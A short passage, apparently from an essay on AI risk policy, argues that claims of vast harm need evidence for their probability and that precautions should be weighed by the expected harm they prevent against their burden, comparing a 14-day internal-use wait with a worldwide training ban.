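A prophet could abuse this reasoning by predicting a harm so vast that no probability seems small enough to ignore. The defence is to require evidence for the probability, and to compare the expected harm a particular precaution would prevent with the burden it would impose. At a probability of 0.5%, a 14-day wait before a company uses its newest model for research is much easier to justify than a worldwide ban on training.
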